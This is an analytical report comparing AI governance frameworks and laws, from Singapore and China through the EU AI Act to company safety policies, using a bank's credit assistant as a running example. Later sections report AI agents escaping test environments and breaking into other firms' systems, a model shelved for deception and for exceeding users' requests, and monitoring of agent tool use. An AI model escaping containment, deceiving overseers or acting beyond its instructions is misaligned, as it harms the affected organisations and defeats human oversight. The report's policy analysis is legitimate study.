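Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework designed specifically for agents. It is guidance for organisations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and has four parts.

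Suppose the bank replaces its drafting assistant with an agent that gathers an applicant's documents, writes the memo and enters a decision in the loan system. Under the first part of the framework, the bank would assess and limit the risks before deployment. It might let the agent read loan files but not record a refusal. Under the second part, which aims to make people meaningfully accountable, the bank would name those responsible and set the points at which someone must approve an action. The third part covers technical controls, such as testing the agent and restricting it to approved tools.

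The fourth part is about users. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, says organisations should tell external users, such as loan applicants, that they are dealing with an agent, what its limits are and how to reach a human. It says staff who use agents in their work need training. A human contact is a modest form of redress, since applicants can complain but have no right to a new decision.

IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie, the additions include case studies and advice on systems of several agents, agents supplied by other companies, and automation bias, people's tendency to defer to automated outputs. Automation bias threatens the framework's second part because an approval step provides little check if the credit officer approves whatever the agent proposes.

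The framework for agents extends Singapore's earlier guidance. IMDA published its first model framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020. Its 2024 framework for generative AI includes incident reporting and third-party testing. Organisations can also use AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit from 2022. Its developers have since adapted it for generative AI, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes.

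### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's framework covers AI in general and includes risks to the state and society. The National Computer Network Emergency Response Center led the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version.

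Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework refines the categories of risk and introduces severity grades based on where and how widely people use a system and how capable it is. It also provides for updating countermeasures as risks change, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, adds that the framework makes technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

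Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in version 2.0 of the framework about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of human control over AI. These concerns add to the Communist Party's older concern about the content that AI systems produce. Sheehan and Singer treat the framework as a roadmap for standards, so its recommendations may matter most for the more detailed documents that follow it. China also has separate, binding rules on generative AI.

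### A veto for affected groups

In all these frameworks, the people an AI system affects can at most be consulted or complain. As is typical, NIST advises organisations to consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which leaves the decision to the organisation that wants to use the system.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose giving affected communities power. They treat these communities as one of seven sources of expertise, alongside technical practitioners, academics, elected representatives, civil society, industry and international partners. They argue that people who have lived with an algorithm's errors know things that audits and simulations cannot capture. An applicant refused by a bank might know, for instance, that its form has no place to explain irregular income.

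Stakeholder groups would have more influence over riskier systems. For low-risk systems, there would be public comments and hearings, and for medium-risk systems, citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk systems, stakeholder groups would share formal authority over decisions, with a right of veto and access to appeals. Oversight committees could also order changes to a system, restrict it or shut it down.

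Sahoo and Chhawacharia would introduce all this in four phases. Cities would run pilot projects in the first two years. Assessments would become compulsory for high-risk uses in years three and four and for medium-risk uses in years five and six. After that, the rules would be open to regular revision. The assessments would use an "Incident Severity Score" that combines the views of different groups. They acknowledge that researchers still have to validate the score on documented failures.

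The proposal is mainly about threats to democracy, and the first compulsory assessments would cover political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters. It is unclear whether or when they would also cover a bank's credit memos. If they did, the veto would help future applicants more than someone the bank has already refused, who needs a way to appeal.

Deciding who should represent the people affected is harder. Loan applicants are not an organised group, and those the bank accepted may want faster decisions while those it refused want more careful ones. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that they have no clear method for identifying legitimate representatives, and that powerful companies and states may resist. Still, the proposal shows by contrast how little formal authority the established frameworks give to anyone outside the organisation.

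### The frameworks compared

The table below compares the frameworks by mechanism. A dash means the mechanism is not a main feature. The column for Singapore combines its 2024 framework for generative AI with the 2026 one for agents.

| Mechanism | NIST framework and Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 | Singapore | China 2.0 | *The Last Vote* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Suggested | Required, including effects on people | Recommended before deployment | Recommended, with grades of risk | Severity score |
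| Documentation | Suggested | Required | Recommended | Recommended | Public dashboards and yearly reports |
| Testing | Suggested before and after release | Annex A control | Recommended, with a toolkit | Recommended | Standard assessments |
| Human oversight | Suggested, with roles left to the organisation | Part of the guidance on responsible use | Approval at set points | Recommended | Panels and committees oversee systems, not single outputs |
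| Monitoring | Suggested | Required | Recommended | Recommended | Tracks effects on democracy and equality |
| Incident reporting | Suggested | Plan for informing users | Recommended | Sharing of information on threats | — |
| Outside audit | Suggested, in proportion to risk | Needed for a certificate | Third-party testing | — | By independent public bodies |
| Redress | Feedback and recourse, with little detail | A way to report adverse effects | A human contact | — | Appeals |
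| Sanctions | None | Loss of the certificate | None | None of its own | Orders to change, restrict or shut down a system |

The established frameworks are strongest on what an organisation can do by itself, such as assessing risks, testing and keeping documents. They cover redress and sanctions in much less detail. This is partly because voluntary guidance cannot impose them, as NIST has no power to fine a bank or give an applicant a right of appeal. But NIST has not described a good complaints process in as much detail as testing, although it could.

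Similar entries across a row of the table can also hide vague guidance. Human oversight appears in every column, but Chaturvedi and colleagues found that papers often mention it without stating who reviews an output, what evidence they use and what authority they have to overrule it. On paper, a bank could satisfy most of the frameworks on human oversight by giving a credit officer two minutes to review each memo.

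### What 1,000 governance documents cover

A handful of frameworks may not be representative. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tried to map the whole field using AGORA, a CSET archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery et al., 2025) classified more than 950 documents in a pilot, and an update of the same name (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) covers more than 1,000.

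An LLM classifies each document by grading how well the text covers each item in a set of lists, including types of risk, economic sectors, stages in the life of an AI system, and actors such as developers and deployers. The update also records each document's legislative status and the kinds of AI it concerns. According to a newsletter summary by learnbydoingwithsteven in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team replaced its five-point scale with three grades (no, minimal and good coverage) because these were more reliable. The team also rewrote its instructions to make the model less overconfident.

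To choose a model for the pilot, the researchers compared five LLMs with six human reviewers on six documents, and picked Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each document required many separate judgements, but six documents cannot represent an archive that ranges from short bills to technical standards. Choosing the best of five models on such a small sample also tends to overstate the winner's performance, because part of its lead may be luck. A fairer test would compare the chosen model with reviewers on new documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation is under way, and that it uses spot checks to find misclassifications and improve the tool.

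CSET gives these preliminary results from the pilot:

| | Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Governance failure; security weaknesses and attacks; lack of transparency or interpretability | AI welfare and rights; risks from multiple agents; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Sectors | Public administration; scientific research and development; national security | Accommodation, food and other services; arts and entertainment; real estate |

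It is unsurprising that the documents cover "governance failure", which refers to inadequate regulation and oversight, because most governance documents exist to deal with that. The low position of multi-agent risks is more informative. Companies now use large teams of agents, and Singapore's May 2026 update responded to a subject that few of the documents in the pilot had covered.

The sector results probably depend heavily on which documents the archive contains. Most come from the United States, and many are government texts. Legislators often write rules for their own public agencies, which would put public administration and national security near the top regardless of what other countries do. The MIT team describes the current patterns as indicative and plans to add more documents from other countries.

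Categories can also mislead. AGORA's entry for the first version of China's framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, lists it as "enacted", although it is not a binding law. Counting enacted documents as laws would therefore overstate how much binding law there is. Coverage grades are limited in a similar way, because they describe what a text discusses, not what it requires. A voluntary guide with a long chapter on discrimination could get a higher grade than a statute that bans discrimination in one sentence.

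## Legal duties and public enforcement

Laws can impose the sanctions that voluntary frameworks lack. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, and adds further duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. In the bank case, the company that sells access to the LLM has the duties of a model provider, and the bank has most of the duties for high-risk use. The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest.

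### Duties on model providers

A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks. In practice, the European Commission (the EU's executive) counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

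A provider of such a model has four main duties under Article 53 of the Act. It must document how it trained and tested the model, and supply the documents to regulators on request. It must explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build it into their own systems. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

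According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is currently classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has an equivalent impact, based on factors such as its number of users, autonomy and the tools it can use.

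By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is over the threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

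Compute is easy to measure and a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to capability because better data and algorithms let developers build stronger models with less compute. For this reason, the Commission can change the threshold, which it says it is reviewing.

Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

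A misread payslip is not a systemic risk in this sense. The argument that it is one would be a little stronger if hundreds of banks used the same model and it misread the same kind of document for all of them. Even then, the risk would have to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and far weaker models can also misread a payslip.

The basic duties help the bank more. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, and the documentation might warn that the model handles scanned tables poorly. But the Act does not require the provider to test its model on payslips, publish an error rate or give notice before an update. If the documentation is inadequate, the bank can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

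### The Code of Practice

A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks leaves a company unsure when it has done enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Those providers are asked to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test their models against it and report the results to the AI Office.

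The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign still has all the duties in the Act. Under Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. Those that follow neither a code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

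Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. A company that meets a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must treat it as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. The code carries no such presumption, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, describes the codes' legal effect as "limited". The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not just for breaking a commitment under the code. It must take such commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

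### Duties attached to high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. It is less clear whether the bank's drafting assistant does this. Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which in EU law means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation.

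The answer therefore depends on what the memos contain. If the model only copies the applicant's income and lists the documents on file, the bank could argue that this is preparatory work. If the memo also comments on whether the applicant can afford the loan, the system evaluates the applicant's economic situation and is probably high-risk, even though a credit officer makes the decision. A bank that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

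Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system with a broad purpose counts as high-risk if any of its intended functions is high-risk, according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. The bank therefore could not avoid the rules by calling the system a general office assistant. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026.

The Act's definition of "provider" includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. Since the bank's staff built the retrieval system around the LLM, the bank would probably be both the provider and the deployer of the credit system. If the bank had bought a finished product, the seller would normally be the provider, unless the bank substantially modified the product or gave it a new high-risk purpose.

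As provider, the bank would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data and write technical documentation. It would have to design the system to record events, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Before using the system, the bank would also have to assess whether the system meets these requirements. The Act lets providers of credit systems do this assessment themselves.

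As the deployer, the bank would have to assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. It would also have to tell applicants that it uses the system, and assess the effects on their fundamental rights before using it for the first time.

Article 25 would also help the bank with its supplier. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. A small bank with little bargaining power could then ask for information about model updates as a legal requirement, although the Act leaves the details to the contract.

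### Which high-risk duties apply now

None of the duties just described for high-risk systems apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as their start date, but the amending regulation postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The official reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Chaturvedi and colleagues rely on the original date when they write that the obligations already apply.

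| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
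| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for providers to bring models released before August 2025 into line |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The postponement may last longer for systems already in use. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the rules cover a high-risk system put into service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the bank launched its assistant in 2026 and left the design unchanged, it could keep using the assistant after December 2027 without taking on the high-risk duties.

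It is unclear how this rule applies to an LLM that the provider keeps updating, because the regulation does not define when those updates become a change in the bank's system. Replacing the model with a new one looks like a significant change of design. A minor update may not be, but it could still change how the system reads tables of figures.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision made with a high-risk system, and it is not in the postponed sections. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so it is doubtful whether an applicant could use this right before December 2027.

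The bank must still take measures today to support its staff's AI literacy, although the 2026 amendments clarified that it need not guarantee any particular level. Financial institutions also already face strict rules on the models they use, and DLA Piper (2026) sees fitting the AI Act around those rules as a key challenge for the sector.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require providers to correct problems or reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

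1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer binding commitments instead.
4. If the Commission is considering a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response.
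5. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

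Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the same maximum fine applies if a provider withholds requested information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. This is sensible because the provider holds most of the evidence. If the maximum fine for obstruction were lower, a company that had broken the rules might find it cheaper to withhold evidence.

The AI Office supervises model providers and most systems, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own models. The bank built its system on another company's model, so it would answer to a national authority, normally its financial supervisor. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is also €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

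Suppose the financial supervisor investigates the wrong income figure and finds that the retrieval system fetched the right payslip. The fault then probably lies with the model, but the bank has no access to the provider's tests. If the supervisor cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Act provides this option for investigations of high-risk systems, so it may be of little use before the high-risk rules apply.

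The AI Office may not have enough staff to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The amending regulation now requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but does not specify an amount.

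### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but a request for information precedes any formal proceeding.

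*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not accused either company of breaching the Act.

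The main legal question is whether the EU AI Act covers internal tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before that point, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. On a plain reading, a company that tests an unreleased model internally has no duties under the Act for that test, even if the test goes badly wrong.

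Several points count against this. The exclusion ends when the provider places a model on the market, so it should not protect tests of a model that customers can already use. Article 55 also requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This fits the theory, which Stanciuc attributes to Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of a single life cycle, which makes it harder to describe a test version as a separate, unregulated model. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

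Another, weaker reply is that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, in which a provider tries out a system for its intended purpose. An agent's accidental escape and attack on a real company does not fit that description well, even though it happens in the real world.

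The case against the companies therefore depends heavily on which models they were testing and whether those models, or earlier versions of them, were already on sale in the EU. The exclusion gives a company a strong defence if it was testing a new model that no customer had used. It would also leave a large gap, since a company could run its most capable model internally for months before any duty under the AI Act applied. The companies would still have to comply with other EU law, because Article 2(8) exempts research only from the Act.

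### Laws in the United States, China and South Korea

Two US states have passed laws on the most advanced models. China regulates services offered to the public, and South Korea combines duties on models with duties on uses, as the EU does.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with more duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
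| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models, with similar thresholds | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data; prevent banned content; label some outputs; handle complaints; undergo a security assessment and register algorithms if the service could influence public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries, which can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend a service |
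| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it | Tell users about generative AI and label its output; manage risks and provide human oversight for "high-impact" uses; meet safety duties for the largest models | The Ministry of Science and ICT, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) after a grace period of at least a year |

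The two state laws are narrower than the EU's rules on models. California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the law is mainly about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. Its penalties are also smaller. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 per cent. Penalties could add up across violations, but a single one would have little effect on the largest companies.

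Neither state law would require the bank to do anything about its credit memos. China's measures would not cover the bank's assistant, because only staff use it, but they would cover a chatbot offered to customers. South Korea's law lists loan screening as a high-impact use, although the bank would first have to establish whether it counts as a business that offers AI-based services or only as a user of them.

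China's rules differ from the others in what they treat as harmful. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power, as well as meet more familiar duties on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Many of the mechanisms are similar, such as an assessment before release, but a Chinese assessment gives much more weight to political content than one under the EU's code.

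### Federal pre-emption in the United States

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Technology companies and the Trump administration have argued that a single national standard should replace state rules on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. It also sought to make some federal funding depend on states' AI policies. In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for a law that would pre-empt many state rules.

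None of these steps repealed SB 53 or the RAISE Act. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The duties in the two laws would end only if Congress passed a pre-emption law, a court struck them down, or the states repealed them. The threat of litigation can still weaken a state law, for instance by making other states reluctant to copy it.

Pre-emption could increase or reduce regulation. Congress could replace state laws with stricter national duties, which would address companies' complaints about conflicting rules. It could also block state laws and put little in their place, which would leave the largest US developers answerable mainly to foreign regulators.

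### Do these laws burden developers or entrench large firms?

Critics of these laws argue that compliance takes money and engineers away from building useful products. They also argue that only large companies can afford to comply, so the rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain.

The second argument is about fixed costs. Suppose a provider needs €2 million a year for lawyers, testing and documentation. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company earning €20 million, but 0.02 per cent for one earning €10 billion. A bank might also prefer the larger provider because its paperwork looks more complete, even if the smaller company's model reads payslips better.

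In its amending regulation, the EU partly accepts that compliance has been too burdensome, and attributes this to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. These problems concern how the EU introduced the rules more than the duties themselves. A company can hardly prepare efficiently for an accuracy requirement before there is an agreed way to show that a system meets it.

Defenders reply that the heaviest duties fall on few companies. Training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is expensive, and California's most extensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on the EU's duties for model providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In its FAQ, the Commission says its approach lets the "vast majority" of developers build on existing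 models without an excessive burden.

That reply works well for the rules on models but less well for high-risk uses, where a small company selling credit software would face many of the same duties as a large one. The amendments offer some relief by letting small and medium-sized companies follow a simpler version of the required quality management system and by capping their fines at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover.

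The EU has not extended that protection to fines on model providers. A small provider with a turnover of €20 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which is 75 per cent of its turnover, while the maximum for a large provider is 3 per cent. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a small company close to the maximum for a minor breach. Still, the rule is hard to reconcile with the EU's stated concern for smaller firms, and the EU could easily fix it.

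Not all smaller companies want weaker enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, criticised Europe's silence after the summer's first break-in by an AI agent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Small companies buy models as well as compete with their makers, so they suffer when a provider withholds information or releases an unsafe system.

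It is too early to measure the size of either effect. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its fining powers for only four months, and the high-risk duties had not begun. A useful study would compare what small and large providers spend on compliance and track whether banks and other customers change suppliers once the duties apply. For now, the entrenchment argument is more convincing for duties that require the same paperwork from every company than for those limited to the largest developers.

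## Rules that AI companies and deployers set for themselves

The EU AI Act may not cover a company's internal tests of a model that no customer has used, and its high-risk duties will not apply to the bank before December 2027. Until then, much depends on rules that companies write for themselves. The largest developers have frontier safety frameworks, which describe when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Deployers such as banks have procedures for approving and supervising AI. A company can usually change its own rules, so it matters whether those rules ever prevent something the company would otherwise have done.

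### How a frontier safety framework works

A company's framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something a model could do that would make severe harm more likely. The company tests its models for that capability and must put certain safeguards in place if a model crosses the threshold. Named people decide whether the safeguards are good enough and can delay training or release if not.

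The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Step | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, one for automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
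| Test | Not fixed in advance; the company sets out its evidence in a risk report every three to six months | Capability tests, which an internal advisory group reviews |
| Safeguards | A company plan for each threshold, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Before release at the High level; during development too at the Critical level |
| Decision, including delay | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation, with oversight by a board committee |
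| Amendment | The same two people propose changes; the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose directors | The advisory group recommends changes; leadership decides |

OpenAI took most of these steps in the summer of 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's agents had also recently been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause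 the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

OpenAI took these costly measures within weeks. But the framework left the company to judge whether Astra had crossed the threshold, which safeguards were sufficient and when training could resume. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a required level of assurance. The requirement for sufficient safeguards is therefore hard to break, because OpenAI also decides what is sufficient.

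Like the EU's rules on systemic risk, both frameworks concern severe harms and do not cover the bank's misread payslip.

### Changing the rules

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. PC Gamer described the new version as dropping a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

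Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. This is a serious argument against a pause of several years but a less convincing one against a delay of a few weeks, and a company that wants to keep up with its competitors has an obvious interest in believing it. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception that may let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

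Smaller changes are easier to miss. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. On 5 May 2026, it moved the deadline for the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had moved staff to another safety goal that would bring more benefit. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

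There are good reasons to let companies revise their frameworks. Nobody in 2023 could have written sensible rules for thousands of agents working inside a company, and a rigid promise might force staff to spend months on a test that no longer measures anything useful. When Anthropic revises its framework, it must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. Employees, journalists and customers can then object if a rule has been weakened, but they have no vote on the change.

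The trust could provide a stronger check. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also needs explicit approval from both the trust and the board when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers already create. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share-offering documents, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

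### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception in tests. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

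For a bank, an agent's exceeding its instructions or misreporting its actions matters more than its helping with biological weapons. An agent that exceeded its instructions might record a refusal that no officer had approved. If it also gave a false account of what it had done, the bank's officers might not find out.

The decision shows that a company will sometimes cancel a finished product after bad test results, but it is weaker evidence that a written framework binds the company. The 2025 framework's High and Critical levels concern dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI did not announce that GPT-6.1 Astra had reached either level. The company appears to have applied a broader standard for alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. In August it had written that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and would now require stronger evidence of alignment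 throughout training.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers have little use for an agent that deceives them, and it had other new models to sell in the meantime. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for an improved model. The cancellation would be better evidence of how strong OpenAI's rules are if the company had had nothing else to sell.

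### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

One of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A company can also cross the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Further conditions apply, such as that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

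"Twice the rate" means two years of normal progress in one year. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for combined growth of 3 × 3 = 9 times. A company at the threshold would achieve two such years of growth in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. METR, an outside evaluator, used unpublished figures in Anthropic's August report to calculate that progress was 1.97 times the normal rate. In the same example, that rate would give growth of 9<sup>1.97</sup>, or about 76 times. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 76 from 81 with confidence, so whether the company has crossed the threshold is partly a matter of judgement.

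Anthropic announced its judgement in its share-offering prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

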